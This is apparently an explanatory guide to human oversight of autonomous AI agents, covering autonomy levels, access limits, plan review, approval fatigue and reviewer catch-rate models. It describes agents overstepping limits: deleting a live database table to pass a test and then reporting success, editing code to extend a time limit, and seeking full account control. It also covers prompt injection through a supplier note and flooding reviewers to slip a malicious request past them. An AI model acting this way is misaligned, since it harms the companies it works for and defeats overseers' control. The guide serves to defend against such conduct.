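# Overseeing autonomous AI agents: how to balance monitoring, trust and intervention

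## What an overseer of AI agents has to do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans steps towards it and carries them out through software tools. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent asked to repair a faulty program may read files, run commands, change records and send messages for an hour before it reports back. Oversight means noticing and correcting what the agent does wrong along the way, and the overseer is the person responsible for doing this.

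The overseer is often also the agent's user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such a user has to get a job done with the agent while judging whether its steps are accurate and safe. Much of the theory of oversight comes from studies of pilots and industrial plant operators, who were in a comparable position long before language models existed.

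### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain the software behind its online shop. The agent takes 400 actions in a working day, where an action is one step through a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. Of these, 300 stay inside the agent's workspace, a private copy of the code that the company can throw away. The other 100 reach outside the workspace to install packages from the internet, send changes to the shared code, alter database records and write to colleagues. On average, one of those 100 is harmful. These figures are illustrative.

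Suppose an engineer gives an AI agent the goal of replacing an outdated payment library. A language model interprets the request and breaks it into a plan: find every program that uses the library, change the version, run the tests, and fix whatever fails. Software around the model executes the plan by passing each command to a tool and returning the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The plan can therefore change during the run. When a test fails because an old database table has the wrong format, the agent deletes the table and builds a new one. The table belonged to the live shop, so this erases a week of customers' orders. The test then passes, and the agent reports success.

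The engineer neither asked for a deletion nor ruled one out. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research organisation Data & Society, call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". It exists because the user delegates decisions about how to reach the goal as well as the work itself. They cite a real case involving The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The developers had put a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

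A person can intervene before, during and after such a run. Before it starts, the engineer can narrow the goal, withhold the password to the live database and correct the draft plan. Passi and Singh call this steering. While the agent works, the engineer can watch its actions, halt it, or answer approval prompts, which hold an action until a person allows or refuses it. Afterwards, the engineer can audit the result and the trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results. In the example, withholding the password would have made the deletion impossible. An approval prompt might have prevented it if the engineer had known, on reading the command, that the table was live. An audit would have found the deletion only after it happened, though perhaps in time to restore a backup.

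### Why a stop button is not enough

That "if" is the subject of the four conditions that Passi and Singh set for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge** is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** means seeing and being able to interpret what the agent does, including its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
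- **Control** is the power to direct the work: to limit the agent's tools and data, to require confirmation for certain actions, to forbid others.
- **Intervention** is stepping in, in time, to pause, redirect, revise, roll back or shut down.

Intervention depends on the other three, as the example of the deleted table shows. An engineer without observation sees only a progress message about repairing failed tests and has no reason to press stop. An engineer who can see the command but lacks knowledge of the system does not recognise that the table is live, or does not expect an agent to delete something that is in its way. An engineer who has both but lacks control presses the button too late, because a deletion can take less than a second. A person has time to stop the deletion only if a limit was set beforehand or the action is put on hold.

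Companies have nonetheless relied on the pause button. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the system would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has been doing. Their judgement comes from fieldwork, not an industry-wide count, but it fits the way OpenAI described its product.

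### Three ways to arrange supervision

In the strictest arrangement, the agent proposes each action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Nothing happens without consent, but the maintenance agent's engineer would face 400 decisions a day, and the agent would sit idle whenever the engineer was at lunch or in a meeting. People often call this arrangement "human in the loop", though many writers use that phrase for any human involvement.

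Under supervision by exception, the agent proceeds until something triggers a person's involvement. Sometimes a person watches the run and interrupts it, an arrangement known as human on the loop. Otherwise, a fixed rule, the agent itself or an automated monitor (a program, usually an AI model, that reviews an agent's actions) escalates an action or a problem, which means passing it to a person for a decision. Most of the work proceeds without delay, but so does a harmful action that neither a person nor a program flags. For example, deleting an "old" database table during a repair may look like routine tidying.

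Auditing happens after the agent has finished, so the overseer can read at a sensible pace and choose which runs to examine closely. Any harm has already happened by then, so auditing alone suits work that the company can undo, such as the 300 edits in the discardable workspace. The overseer also has to check the trace as well as the output. The maintenance agent's final report was accurate about the new library and the passing tests, but the deletion appeared only in the trace.

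*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Kevin Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a finer scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each of five levels after the role the user still has.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | The maintenance agent at this level |
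|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request and offers suggestions | Plans and directs all the work | Suggests code while the engineer replaces the library |
| 2. Collaborator | Carries out its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan; takes over the agent's share at any time | Updates the code while the engineer handles the database |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and executes over long stretches, asking for advice | Comments, requests changes, pauses; may be unable to take over directly | Asks how to treat old tables, then proceeds |
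| 4. Approver | Everything except obstacles it cannot resolve and actions that need a signature | Names in advance the actions that need approval; allows or refuses them | Asks before it deletes a table |
| 5. Observer | Everything | Reads the activity log; uses an emergency off-switch | Deletes the table and logs the deletion |

The levels do not correspond exactly to the three arrangements. The "approver" of level 4 sees only selected actions, and so supervises by exception. If a user must approve every action, the agent has low autonomy, however capable it is. Feng and colleagues emphasize that autonomy is separate from capability, since a developer can set one agent, with the same model and tools, to work at any of the five levels. A company that buys a more capable agent therefore need not give it more autonomy.

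The essay acknowledges unsolved problems at the upper levels. At level 4, a user who has lost interest may approve actions without reading them, and the agent may fail to recognise which actions are important enough to ask about. At level 5, the off-switch is the user's only control, and the essay leaves open what monitoring the user would need in order to know when to use it, which is the stop-button problem again. The levels describe possible designs. The essay proposes a way to measure an agent's level but reports no trial of how well people oversee agents at each one.

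### What earlier automation taught

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined an earlier form of oversight, by operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which is commonly to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. The irony is that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator, while its design leaves that operator badly placed to help.

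Monitoring fails partly because people cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could do so for only about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Judging the computer's decisions is a deeper problem. An industrial plant uses a computer because it decides faster, and on more factors, than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the monitor has no good standard for doing this, and Bainbridge calls the task impossible.

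Taking over is also hard because someone who suddenly has to step in lacks what researchers call situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Unused skills also fade, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

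Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony holds for AI agents. Passi and Singh likewise expect very reliable agents to be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because their users grow complacent. (Passi is an author of both works, so the two opinions are not independent.) AI agents are only partly comparable to earlier automation, however. A maintenance agent can usually wait between actions while a person thinks, which an aircraft in flight cannot, and Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. But an agent can also be harder to oversee, because it may devise a new procedure on every run, while a plant controller follows fixed rules. The agent's overseer therefore has a weaker idea of what normal behavior looks like.

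If full automation and full manual control both have such drawbacks, a designer may want something in between. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding how far to automate each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The maintenance agent might read error logs and diagnose faults with complete freedom, but only propose a repair and leave the engineer to carry it out. Setting a level for each function is more precise than asking how autonomous the whole agent should be. The framework is safer to use as a design checklist than as a way to predict an overseer's performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with a fellow researcher, accept that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions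 often disagree with real-life observations.

How closely people watch a system also depends on how much they trust it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. An overseer with forty prompts waiting, for example, may rely on an AI agent by approving its action without trusting the agent.

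Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of them. In one case of over-trust, the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-trusted automatic controllers and rejected them, although the controllers could have helped. Automation bias is related to over-trust. It is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even "when contradictory evidence is available", as *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* puts it.

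A single overall level of trust is rarely right, because an agent's capability varies from task to task. If the maintenance agent handles library updates almost perfectly and database changes badly, an engineer who trusts it moderately at everything will check the updates too much and the database changes too little. The remedy is to trust particular functions of a system to different degrees, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

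### Checks compete for attention

Even an overseer with well-calibrated trust has limited time. Suppose the engineer has one hour a day to check the maintenance agent. That is nine seconds each for all 400 actions, or 36 seconds each for the 100 that leave the workspace. Checking only ten actions gives the engineer six minutes for each, enough to find out whether a table is live. But if the engineer picks those ten at random from the 100, each harmful action has only a one-in-ten chance of being checked.

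Passi and Singh describe the same dilemma for users: an agent loses much of its practical value if its user must review every action, but a user with too little visibility or control isn't really supervising it. Each check may prevent a harm, but it also takes time and attention that other checks need. A check can also weaken later ones, because people tend to scrutinize prompts less as they answer more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue. An engineer who adds prompts for the 300 workspace edits, which the company could have discarded anyway, cuts the time available to consider a deletion in the live database from 36 seconds to nine.

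## Setting limits and agreeing the plan before the agent starts

The engineer's hour covers more of the maintenance agent's work if fewer actions need checking. Before the agent starts, the engineer can decide which files, accounts and services it can reach, how much it may spend, what it may never do and what it must ask about. A limit requires attention mostly when someone sets it, whereas an approval prompt requires attention every time it appears.

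Passi and Singh divide this preparation into configuration and guidance. Configuration limits what the agent can do, for example by blocking its access to a directory or capping its tool calls. Guidance directs the agent within those limits through instructions, background facts or a corrected plan. An instruction to "leave the live database alone" is guidance, so the agent can still delete a table, while withholding the database password is configuration.

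### Limits that software enforces

Security engineers start from the rule of least privilege, which says that an agent should have only the access its current task needs, and that this access should change when the task does. To replace the payment library, the maintenance agent needs its workspace, a source of packages, a branch of the shared code where colleagues can review its changes, and a test database, but not access to the live database.

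A sandbox enforces part of this by running the agent's programs in an environment cut off from the rest of the machine and from the network. Both restrictions are necessary, because an agent that can reach the internet may send secrets out even if it can't alter system files, and an agent that can alter system files may change the ones that keep it offline. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex coding agent, for example, runs with network access off by default and can edit files only in its workspace. The maintenance agent's 300 workspace actions need so little supervision because they run in a sandbox.

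Limits on cost, running time and starting further agents are easy to forget. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) adds them to the usual limits on tools and data. Its sample specification for a small team of research agents lets the coordinating agent start at most three others and make at most 25 tool calls. It caps the whole run at one dollar, three minutes and 40 calls to a language model, and a person must approve any note before an agent writes it.

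Luo and Leon-Garcia also built a prototype that checks each proposed action against such a specification. In 25 runs of each of three applications, the agents proposed 2, 7 and 7 actions outside their authority. In another 25 runs of each, every agent was shown all the tools, including those it had no right to use, and the proposals rose to 56, 45 and 86. The prototype carried out none of them. Luo and Leon-Garcia say that this is not a security evaluation, and the policies were simple. Still, the rise is a reason to hide the tools an agent may not use, as well as block them.

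A limit holds only if the agent cannot change it. Sakana's AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit, which was set in code it could edit. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a separate program checks every request for more access against the specification, and the agents have no authority to alter the program or the specification.

Even a limit of this kind doesn't prevent harm within the permitted area. An agent with a good reason to change live records can change the wrong ones. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Reading a customer database and emailing a supplier may each be fine, but doing one after the other may leak data. Luo and Leon-Garcia therefore define permitted behaviour over whole sequences of actions, which is harder to enforce. A program can check a spending cap exactly, but deciding whether an email reveals confidential information takes judgement, and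 an automated judge will sometimes get it wrong.

### What instructions can and cannot do

Guidance can cover some of what limits miss. The engineer might tell the agent that the table with the odd format holds customers' orders, or to stop if a database test fails. Programmers often keep such instructions in a context file, commonly named AGENTS.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session.

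Agents follow these files unevenly. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wrote small programs to check whether code that agents contributed to real projects complied with the projects' instructions. They could test 2,053 instructions. The mean compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but the median was 100%, because agents followed most instructions either every time or never. Engineers can therefore check early whether an agent follows an instruction. If it doesn't, repeating the instruction may achieve little, and an enforced rule is more likely to work.

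The percentages are rough. When Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of their checking programs by hand, only 67 tested the instruction correctly. The evidence is also weakest on security, where an overseer would most like an answer, because the study could test only 18 security instructions. Many instructions leave nothing to inspect. For example, the finished files look the same whether or not an agent ran a code checker as instructed.

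More detailed instructions have drawbacks too. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers argued over how much of the method to spell out for an agent. With a sparse prompt, the agent had to make its own assumptions, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. The full prompt cost more to run, and somebody had to think of every detail beforehand. At the extreme, this preparation leaves the user with little work to delegate.

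### Sorting the maintenance agent's actions

To decide which limits to set, the engineer can ask four questions about each kind of action:

1. Can the company undo it, and how much damage would it do in the meantime?
2. How far does it reach: the workspace, the team, the live shop, or people outside the company?
3. What data does it expose?
4. Did the user authorise this action, or only the goal that it is supposed to serve?

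If an action stays in the workspace and exposes nothing sensitive, the agent can go ahead. If an action could do lasting harm and the task does not require it, the engineer forbids it and withholds the tools or access needed to do it. For anything in between, the agent may proceed if the user's request clearly covers the action and the company can easily reverse it; otherwise, the agent asks first.

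The fourth question is the easiest to skip. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes a case in which somebody asked for read-only access to billing and the agent tried to take a role with full control of the account. An automated monitor stopped it. The request had authorised far less access than that. When Anthropic graded coding sessions for harm, it therefore used one scale for severity and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0, for overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for leaking a company's entire source code, with deleting rows from a live database at 7.

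The table applies the four questions to the library replacement. The placements are illustrative.

| Action | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in the workspace | Allow | The company can discard the copy |
| Run tests against the test database | Allow | Nothing in the live shop can change |
| Install a package from the approved list | Allow | The task needs it, and the list keeps out unknown code |
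| Install any other package | Ask | Its code could do anything the agent can do |
| Send changes to a separate branch of the private shared code | Allow | Colleagues see the changes before using them, and can delete the branch |
| Put the changes into the live shop | Ask | The company can restore the old version, but may lose orders first |
| Message a colleague about the task | Allow, up to ten a day | The agent can't unsend a message, but it reaches one person and does little harm |
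| Read customers' names and addresses | Ask | Reading changes nothing, but the data is sensitive and made-up records would usually do |
| Change a record in the live database | Ask | The user asked for a new library, which may not require this |
| Delete a table in the live database | Forbid | The loss may be permanent; an engineer can do it by hand if it is ever necessary |
| Send code or data to a public site | Forbid | The company can't recall a leak |

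A small detail can change which row an action belongs in. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, so a rule has to specify the destination as well as the command. Two competent engineers may also put the same action in different rows, a problem the next section covers.

Setting limits in advance takes foresight, but a list of permitted actions takes less than a list of forbidden ones. The engineer in the example never imagined that an agent would delete a table to make a test pass. With a list of permitted actions, the engineer only has to know what the task needs, and everything else is blocked, including mistakes nobody thought of. The agent will sometimes be blocked from doing something harmless, so it needs a way to request access and give a reason, and a person needs time to consider the request.

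Maintaining the limits is a more serious difficulty, because people under pressure widen them carelessly. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some typed commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command at all, and that another 43% had rules "essentially equivalent in practice" because they let the agent run a programming language such as Python, which can do nearly anything that a typed command can. Someone who meant to stop repeated prompts about Python scripts had, in effect, switched the prompts off. Engineers should therefore review the rules from time to time and let temporary permissions expire with the task. A later section covers widening a limit deliberately because the agent has earned it.

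### Reviewing the whole plan

Limits define what the agent may do in general, while plan review covers what it intends to do on a particular task. The agent drafts its steps, and the overseer reads them together, then approves, corrects or rejects them before it acts. One decision can cover a hundred actions, and the overseer can see how they fit together, which is hard to do when approving each action from a separate prompt.

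Most of the maintenance agent's plan was specific, but its last step, to fix whatever failed, could cover almost any action, and the agent deleted the table while carrying it out. A careful reviewer looks for vague steps like this and asks which systems they may affect, what the agent has assumed, and what it will do if something goes wrong. In this case, it would have been enough to add an instruction to stop and ask if a test failed because of the database.

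People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and it took this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. That may well be right, but the gap has other possible explanations, and a rejection rate doesn't measure what share of problems users catch.

Users may reject plans more often than single requests partly because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objected to each step of a plan as often as to a single request, 3% of the time, and independently of the other steps. The user would then object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39), without scrutinising them any more closely. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands, since the agent writes them when it knows least about the task. And many rejections probably have nothing to do with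 harm. A user may prefer another design, or may have realised on reading the plan that the request was badly worded.

To measure how well reviewers catch harmful steps in plans, researchers would have to insert known ones and count how many the reviewers stopped. Anthropic describes such an experiment for single commands but not for plans. For now, the reasons to review plans are that it takes little effort and makes certain kinds of error visible.

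There is some evidence that people miss errors when they review an agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks in a simulation, found that a plausible plan may mislead users into trusting it, and participants may have overlooked steps that were wrong but convincing. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, having the model refine its plan seemed to raise people's trust without making them better at judging the plan. A tidier revision from the same model is therefore weak evidence that the plan has improved.

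### Holding the agent to the plan

Approving a plan is less useful if the agent then departs from it, as agents often do. Nothing compels a model to follow a plan in its instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to repair faulty software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, patch it and validate the patch. They measured each run's compliance by combining scores for including every phase, keeping the phases in order and avoiding extra ones.

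Compliance varied by model, and some models routinely skipped reproducing the fault. When Liu and colleagues moved that phase to after the patch, one model still did it first, apparently because of its training. Compliance fell by an average of 13% on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for one model and left it about the same for the others, but all of them solved more problems.

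The models were given standard workflows rather than plans that a user had read and approved, and they were small or are now old, so the figures may not apply to current agents. Some departures from a plan are also justified. Some runs succeeded only without the standard plan, because the plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then struggle with it. An agent also needs to be able to change its plan when, for example, a file is missing. The overseer needs to know about the departures that matter, and reminding the agent of the plan cannot guarantee that.

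Permissions can enforce the plan. Once the engineer has approved a plan that touches only the workspace and the test database, the agent should have access to only those two during the run. It can then reorder its steps or try a different repair without asking for approval. If it decides it needs the live database, it has to ask, so the engineer learns that the work has gone beyond the plan.

This also protects an overseer who treats the approved plan as proof of what the agent will do. A plan is only a rough forecast. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, each main step led to a single action, but in ordinary use a step like "fix whatever fails" might produce fifty, none of which the engineer had seen when approving it. The overseer still needs to check the trace against the plan at the end.

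### The forms a checkpoint can take

The engineer has to choose what kind of question the agent asks for actions marked "ask". At a checkpoint, the agent pauses, shows a person what it proposes to do, and resumes once the person's decision is recorded. Plan approval is one kind of checkpoint, and companies that build agent platforms offer several others.

The simplest check is confirmation, a yes or no to one action. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, to ask for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences. OpenAI also added a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email, and had the agent decline some high-risk tasks. Confirmation is quick, but a refusal gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead. The agent may try another way to reach the same goal, which can be worse. In one case at Anthropic,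 an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public site.

A platform can also let the person edit the action before it runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject each tool call. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the details or adds context before the action goes ahead. The engineer could change the command to delete the table into one that renames it, which would get the old format out of the way and keep the orders. Editing takes longer than approving or rejecting, and it requires someone who can write the correct command.

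Sometimes the agent needs a fact rather than permission. "Is this table live?" is then a better question than "May I delete this table?", because the engineer can answer it without working out everything the deletion would do. But the agent will only ask if it notices that it is uncertain. The maintenance agent had assumed the table was a leftover and had no reason to ask, so an enforced rule is also needed as a backup.

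Plan approval catches a bad approach before any work goes into it, but also before the agent has discovered problems such as a failing test or an odd table. The other three forms come later, when the engineer has more facts but sees less of the whole task. For the library replacement, the engineer might approve the plan, answer questions as they arise, and keep confirmation or editing for the actions marked "ask". The decision in each case depends on what the screen shows, and Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted standard for what a reviewer should see at a checkpoint.

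## Choosing which actions wait for a person's approval

The table for the library replacement marks four kinds of action "ask", but the agent can take many actions of one kind in a day. If the maintenance agent corrects 40 records in the live database, the engineer gets 40 prompts, nearly all of them for harmless changes. To decide which prompts are worth a person's time, the engineer needs to know how often people stop the harmful actions they review.

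### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, and L the loss if it is. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer with catch rate c reduces this to p × L × (1 − c), but each review costs k. A company should therefore ask when the review prevents more loss than it costs:

**p × L × c > k**

Suppose, for illustration, that a change to a live record has a 1% chance of causing a $2,000 loss, so the expected loss is $20. A review takes two minutes of an engineer's time, which costs $2 at $60 an hour. The review breaks even if the reviewer catches 10% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches 80% saves an average of $16 per review, well above the $2 cost. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the saving is $2.72, only slightly more than the cost. At 5% it is $1, and the company would do better to let the agent proceed without review.

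The engineer's four questions for sorting the agent's actions help estimate p and L, but not c, which depends on the reviewer, what the prompt shows and how many prompts came before it. k is also larger than it looks, because the agent may sit idle while it waits, and reviewers sometimes refuse a harmless action, so the agent has to find another way to do the job.

If the company can undo a mistake, L is mostly the time it takes to find and repair it, which grows as the agent builds more work on the mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time spent confirming results, locating errors and redoing work. The model gives each step its own chance of success and assumes that one error spoils every later step until the user finds it. In a study with 48 participants, this schedule cut completion time by 13.54%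 compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

The model assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they check it. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. That rate is fairly good, but they were checking finished work with nothing else to do. Users who answer prompts in the middle of a job do much worse.

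### How often people stop a dangerous command

The catch rates of 13.6% and 5% come from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026 with its announcement of auto mode, an automated monitor that reviews Claude Code's commands in place of the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command never ran.

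In 1,053 cases, the testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%) and the monitor blocked it 937 times (89%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor had allowed, or about 5%, so in this study a person added very little as a second check behind the monitor.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

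With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The larger doubts are about what the figure applies to. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision to give that product to most of its customers. The task was also artificial, and testers risked none of their own code or data by approving a command. An engineer whose own database is at risk has more reason to check, but also has a job to finish. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier.

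The comparison also leaves out false alarms, which a later section covers. A monitor that blocked every command would have caught 100%, so the 89% means little without a false alarm rate.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic does not report how many testers had passed 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared, or whether its timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who got that far may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

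Anthropic also infers from the 3% rejection rate for permission requests that many users approve requests by reflex. The low rate is weak evidence by itself, because if only one action in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject 1%.

### Why people stop reading prompts

People may stop reading approval prompts because they are tired, as the word "fatigue" implies, or because they have learned that the prompts are nearly always harmless. A break helps with tiredness, but it won't change that expectation, which is reasonable after fifty harmless prompts.

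Interviews support the second explanation at least as much as the first. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, saw less value in checking after the AI had succeeded repeatedly. Under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI did it, and some described approving commands without examining them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' scrutiny varied with their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of the action. Self-reports like these show that some people know they are not really reviewing, but can't show how many harmful actions people miss.

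Many users eventually switch the prompts off, which reduces the catch rate to zero. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

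Some tools offer to stop asking once a user has approved the same thing several times. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since users may approve out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a tool learns from approvals given without attention, it will keep skipping the check even when the user is attentive again.

### A better prompt raises the catch rate and takes longer

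Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a harmful action if the approval prompt omits what makes it harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what is in the file would see the problem.

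*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts on cases like this one. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt, each judged 12 requests, six of which were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
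| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the gain came from giving reviewers the evidence in any form, and the further gain from arranging it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the share of harmful requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the arranged evidence than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

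In the cost example, raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% would save about $6 more per review, and the extra 17 seconds would cost about 28 cents. The better prompt is worth using even if it makes reviewers refuse a few more harmless actions. But the catch rates are unlikely to carry over to daily work. Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers caught three times as many harmful requests as Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers had no other task, made only 12 decisions, and saw a malicious request half the time. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

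### A model of a reviewer who tires

If every prompt makes the reviewer a little less careful with the next, sending more actions for review may let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose catch rate r depends on the number of reviews n done so far:

**r(n) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, n − C))**

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their catch rate starts to fall. Each review after that lowers the rate by the slope s, until it reaches the floor r_min. Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and the floor to 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Their catch rate then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th review, and it stays there.

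Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with a set of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model scored each action for risk, and actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer. If the cut-off was too high, dangerous actions went ahead without review, and if it was too low, they reached a reviewer who had stopped noticing them. At a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. At a capacity of 10, the best policy let 56% through, compared with 69% when every action was sent, and at a capacity of 50 it let 22% through, compared with 39%.

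This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the advantage of sending reviewers fewer actions follows directly from that assumption. The percentages also depend on a weak risk scorer and a difficult set of actions.

Anthropic's study, published two months later, allows a rough check on the curve. After 50 prompts, its testers' catch rate had fallen to about 30% of its starting value. In the model, the rate falls to 50% of its starting value by the 50th review and to 20% by the 65th, so the assumed decline is not absurd. But the model's starting rate of 100% is far too high, since the testers began at about 17%.

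The model also shows that the cost rule is incomplete, because it treats each review separately. Past the reviewer's capacity, each extra review lowers the catch rate on the ones that follow. Suppose the engineer has done 29 reviews, and the next action has a 0.3% chance of causing a $2,000 loss. With a catch rate of 90%, reviewing it would save an expected $5.40 and cost $2, so the rule favours asking for approval. But if 20 more actions are waiting, each with an expected loss of $20, the extra review lowers the catch rate on each by two percentage points and adds $8 to the expected loss. The full cost of the review is then $10, which is more than the $5.40 it saves, so the engineer should let the action through without reviewing it.

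An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making an agent generate many harmless requests before a malicious one. In another of Turan's simulations, when the policy sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the policy sent only 26% for review, the attack did not begin to work until the agent had generated about 100 harmless actions.

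### Choosing among the maintenance agent's 100 actions

The same formula applies to the maintenance agent, which takes 100 outward actions a day, one of them harmful on average. In this example, the capacity is 25, the slope is 0.02, the floor is 0.2, and the reviewer starts each day fresh. The harmful action is equally likely to come at any point in the day.

If the engineer reviews all 100 actions, the catch rate is 100% for the first 25, averages 59% over the next 40, and is 20% for the last 35. The overall chance of catching the harmful action is (25 + 23.6 + 7) ÷ 100, or about 56%.

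Suppose instead that a program or a set of rules selects 30 of the 100 actions as the riskiest. The engineer's average catch rate over 30 reviews is 99%. If the selection includes the harmful action 80% of the time, the chance of catching it is 0.80 × 0.99, or 79%, which is higher than when the engineer reviews all 100.

Reviewing 30 actions is better than reviewing all 100 only if the 30 include the harmful one more than 56% of the time. A random selection would include it 30% of the time, so the method for choosing the 30 has to be nearly twice as good as chance.

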